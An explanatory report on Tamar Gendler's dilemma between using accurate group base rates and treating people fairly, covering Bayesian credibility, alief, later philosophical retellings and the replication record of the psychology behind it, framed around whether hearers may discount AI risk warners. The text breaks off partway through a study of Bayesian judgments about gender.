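# Gendler's dilemma between accurate base rates and equal treatment, and whether it applies to people who warn about AI

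## What is a base rate, and how does it bear on whether to believe someone?

Gendler's dilemma is a problem in the theory of knowledge about what people should do with accurate statistics on social groups. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2011) argued that people in a society divided by race fall short of full rationality whether they use such statistics or ignore them when making assumptions about people of other races. Hearers use the same sort of information to decide how far to believe a speaker, and they sometimes judge speakers as a type, including people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy humanity. Whether the two cases raise the same problem depends partly on elementary probability theory, which is easier to follow in examples that involve neither race nor AI.

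### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of a group that has some trait, which someone can know before learning anything about a particular individual. The reference class is the group whose base rate a person applies to that individual. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), about 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the base rate of death for a randomly chosen American was 0.87%. Of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, so the base rate for that group was 8.2%.

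An eighty-year-old woman belonged to both groups and to many others, such as women, smokers or non-smokers, and residents of Ohio. Each group has its own death rate, and the rates alone don't show which one to apply to her. A narrower group is usually the better guide because it reflects more of what people know about her, but a very narrow group has too few cases to give a reliable rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. It also arises when people decide whether to believe a speaker. Someone who warns of a flood may be a hydrologist, a resident of the valley and a long-standing opponent of the local dam, and those three groups may have very different records of being right about floods.

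### Combining a base rate with other evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, running from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a credence when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

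The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. This form is useful because it separates how plausible the claim was to begin with from how strongly the evidence favours it, which people easily confuse. People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree about the likelihood ratio.

Gendler illustrates the use of base rates with a problem from a CIA training manual, Richards J. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It is adapted from a taxicab puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. During the Vietnam War, a fighter plane fires on an American reconnaissance mission at twilight. Of the fighters in the area, 85% are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The American pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian. When tested under suitable conditions on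 a sample of jets, half with Vietnamese markings and half with Cambodian, the pilot identified 80% correctly. The task is to estimate the probability that the attacker was Cambodian.

Most people who try the problem answer well over 50%, and many say about 80%. The correct figure is 41%. The easiest way to see this is to imagine 100 such encounters and count.

| | Pilot says "Vietnamese" | Pilot says "Cambodian" | Total |
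|---|---|---|---|
| Jet is Vietnamese | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Jet is Cambodian | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The pilot calls 29 jets Cambodian, but only 12 of them (41%) are. The other 17 are Vietnamese, and they outnumber the correct identifications because there are so many more Vietnamese jets. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the report, the odds that the jet is Cambodian are 15 to 85. The pilot is four times as likely to say "Cambodian" when the jet is Cambodian (80%) as when it is Vietnamese (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 60 to 85, or 12 to 17.

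The answer would be 80% if half the jets in the area were Cambodian, as half of those in the test were. Giving that answer here commits the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a case by its particulars while ignoring how common the thing was in the first place. The particulars are individuating evidence, meaning evidence about this person or this claim beyond membership of a group. Such evidence still matters once the base rate is taken into account. The pilot's report raises the probability that the jet was Cambodian from 15% to 41%, a large increase for one person's sighting at dusk. A report from a pilot who was right 95% of the time would raise it to 77%.

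People neglect some base rates more than others. In a variant of the same problem, the two air forces are the same size, but Vietnamese jets carry out 85% of the attacks. The arithmetic is the same, yet most people now take the 85% into account and estimate roughly even odds, apparently because the figure suggests a cause, namely that one side has a tendency to attack. A stereotype also typically attributes a tendency to a group, so it may be the kind of base rate, or supposed base rate, that people find easy to use.

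### From the jet to the pilot

Working out the answer in the pilot example means deciding how far to believe the pilot. The 15% is a fact about the claim and would be the same whoever made the report, while the 80% is a fact about the pilot. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applied the same reasoning to anyone who professes expertise. The evidence is that this person believes a hypothesis, and its likelihood ratio is the probability that she would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that she would believe it if it were false.

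Credibility is the everyday name for something close to this. It is how far a hearer takes a speaker to be competent and sincere on the matter at hand. The two parts come from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on testimonial injustice, the wrong that a hearer does a speaker by disbelieving her out of prejudice. Altanian and Baghramian (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice and Trust*, note that such prejudice makes the hearer doubt at least one of them. A speaker's report can be worthless as evidence if either competence or sincerity is missing. Reports from a pilot who cannot tell the markings apart and from a pilot who says "Cambodian" whatever he sees both have a likelihood ratio of 1. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A speaker who receives less credibility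 than that evidence supports suffers a credibility deficit.

Hearers seldom have test results for the person in front of them, so they rely on what they know about a group that person belongs to. Suppose nobody had tested the pilot, and an intelligence officer knew only that pilots on twilight missions identify jets correctly 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio would drop from 4 to 1.5, and the probability that the jet was Cambodian would drop from 41% to 21%. Lowering the pilot's credibility in this way, because of a class the pilot belongs to, is a class discount. If the 60% figure is accurate and the officer has nothing else to go on, 21% is the right credence. The officer would be making a mistake, however, by continuing to use 60% after seeing this pilot's own score of 80%, with no reason to doubt that it carried over to twilight.

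Two features of the arithmetic are easy to miss, and both matter a good deal for speakers who bring unwelcome or improbable news.

Giving someone's word no weight does not refute what they said. If the officer decides that the pilot's word is no evidence either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 15%, where it stood before the pilot spoke, not to zero. To go below 15%, the officer would need reason to think that the pilot is more likely to say "Cambodian" when the jet is Vietnamese than when it is Cambodian. A spy might do that, but it is a much stronger accusation than incompetence or bias.

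The other concerns false alarms. Of the pilot's 29 reports of Cambodian jets, 17 are wrong. A critic who looked only at those reports might conclude that the pilot is unreliable, although the pilot identifies four jets in five correctly. Anyone who reports rare things with less than perfect accuracy can be wrong in most of those reports and still be well worth listening to. If the critic then treats 12 right to 17 wrong as the pilot's likelihood ratio and multiplies it by the original odds of 15 to 85, the probability that the jet is Cambodian comes out at 11%, lower than the 15% it would be if the pilot had said nothing. The critic has counted the rarity of Cambodian jets twice, once in the starting odds and again as a fault in the pilot.

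### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the person

In the case of the jet at dusk, the hearer has little to go on except the pilot's word. Often a speaker also gives reasons, and a hearer who can follow them may not need to rely much on the speaker. On Goldman's account, a hearer who can see for himself that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion has evidence about the claim. If he cannot, he may still notice that one party to a debate answers every objection while the other never manages to, and infer that the first probably knows more. That is evidence about the person, even though it comes from listening to arguments. Goldman warns that it must be used carefully, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than she is.

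Other evidence about the person includes credentials, the agreement of other experts, interests and biases, and past record. Goldman thinks past record may be the best source of evidence a layperson has, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only a specialist can assess today. For example, few people can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

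Interests are usually easier to find out about, and the hearer often learns of them through a statistic about a class. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows this has some reason to give a favourable company-sponsored study less weight, even without finding anything wrong with it. How much less is harder to say, because it depends on what explains the gap. Companies may slant their results, or they may mainly fund trials of drugs that already look promising. A difference in what members of two classes conclude is therefore weaker evidence than a difference in how often they turn out to be right.

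Classes also matter when several speakers agree. If a second pilot, equally accurate, had independently called the jet Cambodian, the likelihood ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16 and the probability would rise to 74%. If the second pilot merely repeated whatever the first one said, the probability would stay at 41%. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many there are. A second speaker's agreement adds evidence only if that speaker is more likely to concur when the claim is true than when it is false. So a hearer may reasonably give the tenth member of a like-minded group less weight than the first. This does not lower the first member's credibility, and it does not apply to members who checked the matter for themselves.

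Philosophers disagree about when a hearer should believe a speaker he knows nothing about, such as a stranger who tells him that his team won last night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that he needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable before he is justified in believing her, while non-reductionists hold that he may believe her unless he has reason not to. On either view, what he learns about the speaker can change whether he is justified in believing her. In an example from Goldman, a passer-by who utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition deserves more belief if she is a professor of mathematics than if she is nine years old. Nobody would call that prejudice, even though it judges the speaker by a group she belongs to and the child might be right.

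### People who warn about AI

In this report, an AI risk warner is someone who says publicly that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most people who hear this claim cannot check it, so they rely on what they know, or think they know, about the person making it. Some apply a class discount, which means they give a warner less credibility because they place her in a group such as "doomsayers" or "industry insiders". Does discounting AI risk warners by class pose the same dilemma that Gendler found in judgements across race?

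## What dilemma did Gendler describe?

After the problem of the fighter plane, Gendler tells a story about the historian John Hope Franklin, author of *From Slavery to Freedom*. In the summer of 1995, Franklin learned that President Clinton planned to award him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. The night before the ceremony, he gave a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club, a Washington social club where he was a member. As they walked through the building, a woman called him over, handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin recalled patiently telling her to try one of the uniformed attendants.

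The woman was wrong about Franklin, but Gendler says that her error does not seem to have been base-rate neglect. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black. Suppose twenty black attendants and two black members were in the club that evening. A black man in the lobby would then be ten times as likely to be an attendant as a member, before the woman noticed anything else about him. Someone following the CIA manual's advice about prior probabilities would have leaned the same way. Gendler hedges, adding that things are more complicated and that the odds were "perhaps" high enough to make the guess rational even though Franklin wore a suit and the attendants wore uniforms.

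Gendler removes the word "white" before "woman" when quoting Franklin's account, and mentions that Franklin was black only after the story is over. Gendler wagers that most readers had worked it out by then from the title of his book or from the coat check. They had relied on the same sort of background knowledge as the woman, and happened to be right. In a footnote, however, Gendler adds that most books on African-American slavery are by authors who are not black, so readers who guessed from the title relied on an association that only felt like a statistic. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type. This matters for the dilemma because a person who ignores a false association loses no accuracy.

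### Alief

Gendler argues that people need categories because the world is too complicated to deal with each thing separately, and a single encounter with a thing reveals only a few of its features. So people sort things into kinds and expect a new member of a kind to resemble the old ones, as infants do before they can talk. Gendler holds that people also sort one another this way and could not manage without it. In a society with a long history of treating races differently, people learn race as one of these categories.

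Once a category is familiar, its associations come to mind automatically. Gendler calls this sort of response an alief, an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. In the standard case, an alief combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act.

Gendler's example is a visitor standing on the glass walkway that projects over the Grand Canyon. She may believe without reservation that the glass will hold her, but she still sees what looks like the edge of a cliff, she feels that she is in danger, and her body prepares to retreat. Her eyes keep going back to the river far below. She starts to tremble, which makes her more uneasy. In Gendler's looser phrasing, she believes that the walkway is solid but alieves that it is precarious. Arguing that the walkway is safe is little use, since she already believes it. She may do better to look away,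 imagine that the floor is opaque, or ask a friend to block her path if she tries to leave. All of these take some effort, and she may prefer to go inside.

On Gendler's account, racial associations work much like the visitor's fear of heights, though she has good reason to keep her fear and an egalitarian would rather be rid of the associations. People who grow up in the United States learn the stereotypes of black Americans whether or not they believe them, and Gendler cites survey evidence that prejudiced and unprejudiced people know them equally well. At least sometimes, simply knowing a stereotype is enough to activate it. This happens even to people who have spent their lives opposing the stereotypes. Gendler quotes the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson on how painful it was to hear footsteps in the street, start thinking about robbery, and feel relieved on turning round to see someone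 white.

A person whose aliefs conflict with her beliefs thinks less well as a result. Gendler gives three examples from experimental psychology: people recognise faces of another race less well, they do worse on a test when a stereotype about their own group comes to mind, and they tire mentally after talking to someone of another race if they have to hold unwanted associations in check. The second effect falls on members of the stereotyped group, and the third on people who are trying not to act on a prejudice.

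### The trouble with not knowing

Gendler argues that people who tried to prevent the harm by not acquiring the associations would have to remain ignorant of some facts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that people refuse to consider because they offend a community's values. In their experiments, many participants accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods but refused to use the figures once they learned that the risk tracked race. Gendler calls this refusal "epistemic self-censorship on non-epistemic grounds".

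The fault is declining to think about a statistic, which is different from declining to act on it. An insurer could study the figures and then decide not to set prices by them, to spread risk fairly. Gendler allows that a person with a broad enough view of the matter might consider the data and then discount it, and she does not think an insurer's lost profit is necessarily bad.

Gendler's harder example is crime. In the mid-1990s the homicide arrest rate for black people was more than ten times the rate for white people in 23 of the 80 largest American cities. Gendler notes that arrests exaggerate the difference in offending, that black people are also disproportionately the victims, and that the explanation lies in the country's legacy of racial injustice. A tenfold ratio is also compatible with a very low rate in both groups. Still, Gendler assumes that rates of offending do differ, and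 that a person could be unaware of this only by cultivating ignorance of a striking feature of American society. The philosopher Alex Madva points out a further problem with such ignorance in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*: a person who managed to forget the stereotypes could no longer recognise the injustices that people suffer when others stereotype them.

Someone who does learn the crime figures has the opposite problem. According to Gendler, she will tend to associate crime with black men more readily than with white men, and so risks the three costs. Gendler writes of people who disavow the "normative content" of such associations, which presumably includes the idea that black people are dangerous by nature or deserve less trust. They can hardly reject the statistic itself, which they know to be true.

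The two options are less evenly matched than they seem. If merely knowing what other people think is enough to trigger the associations, a person who avoids the crime figures will have the associations anyway. As Gendler says, she would have to be unaware of both the stereotypes and the statistics to be free of them, and hardly anyone who grew up in the society could manage that. Most people who refuse to learn the figures would therefore neglect the base rate and still be harmed somewhat by their aliefs. Unless the figures make the associations much stronger, learning the figures looks like the better choice epistemically.

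People could also end the conflict by endorsing the stereotypes. Gendler listed this in a 2008 paper as a third possible outcome, in which people change their ideals to fit their aliefs. In 2011 she excluded it by limiting her argument to people who disavow the racial categories around them.

### Two kinds of irrationality, or rationality against fairness?

Gendler gives several versions of the dilemma. An early one, offered as a "not completely accurate" slogan, is that people must either go without certain background information or spend energy regulating the associations that come with it. The final section, under the heading "The sad conclusion", presents a choice between "explicit irrationality through base-rate neglect" and "implicit irrationality" through encoding associations that one rejects on reflection.

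Both versions set one epistemic fault against another. The person who ignores the base rate reasons badly about the world, and the person who absorbs it ends up with attitudes that conflict with each other. The choice is not between a fair option and an unfair one. This is the original dilemma, and it fits the paper's stated aim. Gendler assumes that racial inequality has moral costs and wants to show that it also has epistemic costs.

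Just before the final section, however, Gendler writes that living in a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". That sounds like a choice between thinking well and treating people fairly, and the surrounding discussion supports that impression. It includes work by Farmer and Terrell (2001) on criminal justice. If one group commits more crime than another, a society that wanted only to minimise crime would convict that group's members on weaker evidence, and so would convict more innocent members of that group. Farmer and Terrell estimated that removing the racial inequality in wrongful convictions would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year. Gendler finds this extremely disturbing but treats it as peripheral to the argument.

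The remark about equity and the closing formula make different claims. If both options are irrational, as in the closing formula, nobody in such a society can be fully rational. But if rationality conflicts with equity, somebody could be fully rational by giving up equity, and Gendler does describe a "perfectly rational decision maker" who behaves differently towards members of different races. One way to reconcile the two passages is to suppose that this decision maker has no ideals that conflict with the statistics, while the closing section concerns people who do.

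Commentators read the dilemma in two ways. The more common reading treats it as a conflict between accuracy and fairness. *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, by the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot, instead treats both sides as purely epistemic, with the three psychological costs on one side and base-rate neglect on the other. Lassiter and Ballantyne, in *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism*, also take Gendler to conclude that some epistemic costs are unavoidable.

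### The ethical–epistemic retelling

Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, describes the common reading of the dilemma in order to argue against it. Two people, Farah and Timothy, are choosing candidates for a junior research post in societies where most senior scientists are men. Farah reads applications that omit the candidates' gender. Timothy can see their gender, and he automatically associates the men more strongly with scientific leadership, which reflects who holds the senior posts. Farah seems to have made the more ethical choice, while Timothy seems more likely to judge the candidates accurately. This apparent conflict is the ethical–epistemic dilemma, in which a person must either use the base rate and wrong someone or ignore it and be less accurate.

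The earliest work that Puddifoot lists as presenting the dilemma is Kelly and Roedder (2008), which appeared three years before Gendler's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes one of their examples, a "savvy grader" who ought to know about research on implicit bias (automatic and unintended associations with social groups) and adjust her grades to compensate. If bias has pushed some of her grades too low, the adjustment makes them both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy conflict in this example only if the grader's expectations reflect a true difference between groups, because correcting for them then looks like ignoring evidence.

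The philosopher Andy Egan (2011) weighed the two kinds of value against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egan traces such conflicts back at least to Pascal, who argued for believing in God because of what the believer stood to gain. A more ordinary example is the belief "I am brilliant", which may be good for a person even if it is false. In a passage that Madva quotes, Egan sets out three options. People can use social categories unreflectively and make bad stereotyped judgements, use them and work to suppress those judgements, or avoid them and miss the base rates. Madva understands Egan to favour some mixture of the last two and to think the epistemic loss is worth bearing. This is a natural answer if the question is whether to give up some accuracy for fairness, but it is less help to someone choosing between two kinds of irrationality, because it doesn't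 say which is worse.

The philosopher Rima Basu gives the starkest retelling in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, which changes Franklin's story. Agnes and Esther belong to a Washington club where male guests and male staff all wear tuxedos. All the staff are black, but only a few of the members are. Agnes sees a well-dressed black man standing to one side near the coat check and tells Esther that he is a staff member who can take their ticket. His clothes give her no reason to think otherwise, so she has a better excuse than the woman at the Cosmos Club.

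Basu first describes the choice much as Gendler does, as one between losing information and having to manage the biases that come with it. Basu then restates it as a choice between what Agnes epistemically ought to do, which is to respond to the statistics, and what she morally ought to do, which is not to make assumptions about the man because of his race. The restatement leaves out the effort of managing one's own associations and adds the man whom Agnes has misjudged. Gendler's dilemma burdens the person who has the associations, but in Basu's restatement the burden of one option falls on someone else, who has grounds for complaint.

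Basu explains the complaint as a wish that others relate to people as they are, not as their race or gender would lead one to expect. Someone who forms beliefs about a person the way astronomers form beliefs about planets, as objects to observe and predict, fails to relate to them as a person. The experience is also repeated. Basu cites Barack Obama's remark that every black professional man his age has waited for his car outside a restaurant and had somebody hand him their keys. On this view, the man has a legitimate complaint however much evidence the other person had. This makes the retelling hard to answer by simply telling people to reason more carefully.

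The retelling also has a political drawback, which Basu reports from the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018). If opposing racism requires people to ignore evidence, then anti-racists are irrational, as some of their opponents say. Saul's worry is a reason for philosophers to be careful about describing the cases this way, but it doesn't show that the description is false. Basu does think it is false, and holds that moral considerations can change how much evidence a belief needs, a view known as moral encroachment.

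### What makes a case count

Gendler discusses race in America but says that the problem arises for "any prevalent yet disavowed categorization schema", meaning any way of sorting people that is common in a society but that the person concerned rejects. She then makes an even broader claim, that people can expect to be worse off epistemically whenever their automatic responses diverge from their considered commitments. This claim is too broad to identify the dilemma, because it also covers the visitor on the glass walkway, who is not judging anyone.

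The racial example has four features that help show whether another case resembles it, although Gendler does not provide a list of requirements. The two versions of the dilemma rely on these features to different degrees.

| Condition | Original dilemma | Ethical–epistemic retelling |
|---|---|---|
| The statistical difference is real | Required | Required |
| The difference results from injustice | True of the racial case, but not part of the general claim | Usually assumed |
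| The judge rejects the category | Required | Not required |
| Using the category harms or wrongs the person judged | Suggested, but not required | Required |

Gendler herself sets the first condition, which is that the difference must be real. Ignoring a difference that doesn't exist is not base-rate neglect, and Madva explicitly says that there is no dilemma if the beliefs in question are false or unjustified.

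Gendler also says that injustice explains the racial differences, and that this is part of why racial categories are unavoidable, but she leaves injustice out of her general claim about disavowed categories. Injustice matters more to Basu, who thinks past discrimination produced the pattern that now makes Agnes's guess a good one. But a judgement can seem unfair even when the statistic behind it has an innocent origin. In another of Basu's examples, a bus hits a car at night in a town where the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses. A court would not find the company liable on that figure alone, and Basu thinks it would be unfair to hold the company liable on that basis, although nothing in the story suggests that the company gained its large share unjustly.

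Gendler also requires the judge to reject the category. A committed racist who learns the crime figures has no ideals that conflict with his associations, so he spends no effort suppressing them and escapes that part of the original dilemma, although he may treat people far worse than a conflicted egalitarian would. In the retelling, the judge's attitude to the category makes no difference. Franklin would have had the same complaint whatever the woman at the Cosmos Club thought about racial equality, and Basu never says what Agnes thinks about it.

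The condition about harm comes from the retelling, though Franklin's story and the word "equitable" both suggest it. It excludes some cases that meet the first two conditions and could meet the third. Puddifoot, in *Stereotyping Patients*, imagines a patient from a poor background in a city where bad housing has caused lead poisoning in deprived areas. The symptoms are easily mistaken for those of other conditions, and a doctor who considers the patient's background may think of lead sooner. The difference between rich and poor patients is real, it plausibly results from injustice, and the doctor may dislike sorting patients by class. Yet using the statistic helps the patient, and Puddifoot argues that treating patients fairly can require it. The doctor may still have associations with poverty that she would rather not have, so the original dilemma can remain even when using the statistic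 is both accurate and fair.

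## Does the evidence behind Gendler's costs hold up?

In the original dilemma, learning the crime figures and living with unwanted associations is a bad option only if the associations impair a person's thinking. Gendler relies on three bodies of psychological research to show that they do. She wrote in 2011, before psychologists had repeated much of this work with large samples, and some of it has since replicated poorly.

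### Recognising faces

In a typical experiment on face recognition, people see a series of faces, perhaps 12 black and 12 white. A little later they see a second series and say whether each face appeared in the first. People recognise more of the faces they have seen, and mistake fewer new faces for old ones, when the faces are of their own race. The psychologists Christian Meissner and John Brigham found both differences in a 2001 review of nearly 40 studies with more than 5,000 participants. Eyewitnesses outside the laboratory also have more difficulty recognising faces of other races.

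This is the best supported of the three effects, but its cause matters for the dilemma. Gendler concentrates on the idea that a viewer can take in only a few facts about a face she sees briefly. On this account, a white viewer notes the race of a black face but not of a white one, so she can take in less about other features, such as the eyebrows. In the same way, a long-distance telephone number is harder to remember than a local one because it includes the area code. One piece of evidence is that white participants find a black face among many white ones faster than a white face among many black ones. People similarly find a Q among Os faster than an O among Qs, apparently because an extra feature is easier to spot than a missing one.

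Gendler describes two other explanations, neither of which involves racial stereotypes. People who live mostly among their own race get more practice with its faces. People also remember a face less well when they think it belongs to an outsider, even one of their own race, as when an experimenter labels it as that of a student at another university. The philosopher Joshua Mugg (2013) used the second explanation to object that the cost comes from dividing people into insiders and outsiders, not from racism.

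Even the explanation Gendler concentrates on involves noticing race, not associating it with crime or anything else. Someone who had never seen a crime statistic would presumably still confuse faces. If so, she bears this cost whether or not she learns the figures, and it gives her no reason to prefer either option.

### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is the worry that one will confirm a bad stereotype about one's own group. The hypothesis is that this worry makes people perform worse. In 1995 the psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave black and white college students a 30-minute test of difficult verbal questions from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. They told some students that the test diagnosed intellectual ability, and others that it was a laboratory exercise in problem solving. After adjusting for earlier SAT scores, they found that black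 students did worse than white students when the test was described as diagnosing ability, and equally well when it was described as an exercise. Because the adjustment compares students with similar SAT scores, the two groups' raw scores may still have differed in the second case.

Gendler is interested in how threat affects a person's knowledge. She may be temporarily unable to recall something she knows, or she may lose confidence in it and, for example, check three times that 11 × 11 is 121.

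Hundreds of studies reported the effect in other groups and tasks, but many were small. More recently, researchers have run large tests after committing to a design and an analysis in advance. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a 2005 experiment in which women did worse on a mathematics test when told it measured gender differences. Psychologists often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The *d* was −0.82 in the original experiment, with 45 women, and −0.006 in the replication, with 822. Flore and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, tested 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14 and found no effect among the girls, even when they took account of the girls' anxiety about mathematics or the difficulty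 of the test.

Those results concern women and mathematics, whereas Gendler's main subject is race. *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores* reports that a study at a historically black university repeated the design of earlier studies and found no effect, whether the experimenter was a black woman or a white man. Students may feel the stereotype least at such a university, so the effect could still occur elsewhere. A much larger test, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, was planned for about 2,700 black students at 27 American sites, with three procedures meant to increase the threat and three meant to reduce it. The team was still drafting its main paper in January 2026, according to the project's newsletter (Eftekhari, 2026).

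The psychologist Mary Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for more than twenty years, defends the concept in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the threat is the worry itself, and that scores fall only when the worry is active, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. She thinks many failed replications did not meet these conditions. She also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) in which the effect on women's mathematics scores has faded over time but the effect of racial stereotypes seems to persist.

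Murphy has a point about stakes. Oren Shewach, who worked on another large meta-analysis, says in PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small* that fewer than 10% of the studies gave participants any real incentive to do well. But the worry alone is not enough for Gendler's argument, which requires that threatened people become less able to use what they know. The best tests with women and mathematics have found no sign of that in their scores, though the question is still open for race.

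Mugg objects that this cost falls on the targets of a stereotype and not on the people who apply it. Gendler could accept this, since she wants to show that racial categories have costs for everybody. A harder problem for the dilemma is that a black student isn't choosing between two costs. She can't escape stereotype threat by ignoring statistics, because it depends on what she thinks other people believe.

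### Tiredness after talking

The third body of research comes closest to the evidence the dilemma requires, because it concerns people who are trying not to act on their associations. In experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson and colleagues, white students took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words into pairs of categories. Someone who sorts faster when black faces share a category with negative words than when they share one with positive words is said to associate black faces with negative words. The students later talked to a black or white person posing as the laboratory's student manager.

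They then did the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "red" is printed in green, they must say "green" rather than read the word. On average, students did worse after talking to a black person than after talking to a white one, although the conversations were polite in both cases. Among those who had talked to a black person, the students with the strongest negative associations did worst. Gendler concludes, partly from brain scans, that they had used mental effort to hold back their automatic responses.

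This explanation applies ego depletion, the more general theory that using self-control for one task leaves less for the next. Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested the theory in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Their data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), a study of 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, reports a small but significant effect of 0.10.

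Ego depletion has recently found stronger support in a study that used a more tiring task. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that tests control of eye movements, then measured their self-control on a different task. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, they found effect sizes of 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. So depletion seems to be real, but it may take a long and tiring task to produce much of it.

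None of these projects studied conversations between people of different races, so they bear more on the explanation of Richeson's results than on the results themselves. A short, polite conversation seems much less taxing than half an hour of eye-movement tests, though perhaps not for a nervous student. In exploratory analyses, Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. Richeson also compares interracial contact to other sources of stress, and stress could slow someone down without using up any mental resource. The slowdown might then come more from unfamiliarity or fear of giving offence than from disavowed stereotypes, although this would not by itself explain the link with the association test.

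Researchers also disagree about what tests of this kind can predict. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), researchers with opposing views jointly studied whether such measures predict discrimination by white Americans. They concluded that their results could support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading.

Mugg gives a different reply, citing work by the psychologist Ellen Bialystok to argue that constant use of executive functions, the abilities involved in self-control, can be good for a person. But Gendler's claim is about short-term fatigue, and Mugg's argument shows at most that the long-term benefit might outweigh it. Running, similarly, makes people fitter over months but still tires them the same day.

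### Must the associations come to mind?

Lassiter and Ballantyne, who read the dilemma as purely epistemic, accept most of the psychology but dispute that having a biased association is enough to incur the costs. A person may have absorbed a lot of biased information from her surroundings, they argue, but it does harm only when something activates it. They conclude that people can avoid the costs by changing their immediate surroundings to remove whatever activates it. Gendler leaves room for this reply when she says that knowing a stereotype triggers the associations "at least some of the time".

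Lassiter and Ballantyne consider the objection that people who know about their biases will spend effort guarding against them even when the biases are dormant. They answer that this effort comes from awareness of the bias, not from the stored information. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the effort less tiring.

A harder problem arises when the omitted information is relevant. Suppose Farah reads job applications that leave out the candidates' gender, as Lassiter and Ballantyne would recommend. She loses nothing if gender would add no information about the candidates, but if it would, she avoids the associations by going without a base rate, which is the other cost in Gendler's dilemma. Lassiter and Ballantyne reply that failing to call something to mind is not always base-rate neglect. Their example is a man who bakes a cake for a party and forgets that one guest is lactose-intolerant.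 He has not neglected a base rate, but his forgetting still means that the guest can't eat the cake.

### Refusing base rates and using them anyway

Gendler's evidence that people neglect base rates for moral reasons is the insurance study by Tetlock and colleagues (2000). Most participants, especially those who called themselves liberals, rejected figures on risk once they learned of the link with race. Tetlock and colleagues group such forbidden base rates with putting a price on sacred values and imagining alternative histories that offend one's religion, which people also resist thinking about. This grouping supports Gendler's view that participants were censoring their own thoughts. But the insurance question was about what a company may charge, so the experiment is better evidence that people refuse to act on a statistic than that they refuse to believe it.

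Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, separated the two more cleanly, using gender instead of race. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. The statistical answer is the man, because most doctors are men and nurses also perform some minor surgery. But 93% said the two were equally likely. Participants then rated "person X", who had given the statistical answer, as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent, with an average score of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, participants who could share 30 cents with person X gave an average of 4 cents if he had picked the man and 10 cents if he had called the two equally likely.

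Cao and colleagues then asked a different group of participants to imagine a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and to estimate the chance that each was the doctor. The participants estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant's second answer should have been.

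| Average probability of being the doctor | Before the news about surgery | Afterwards, by Bayes' rule | Afterwards, as participants answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 68.7% | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Woman | 29.6% | 72.2% | 78.0% |

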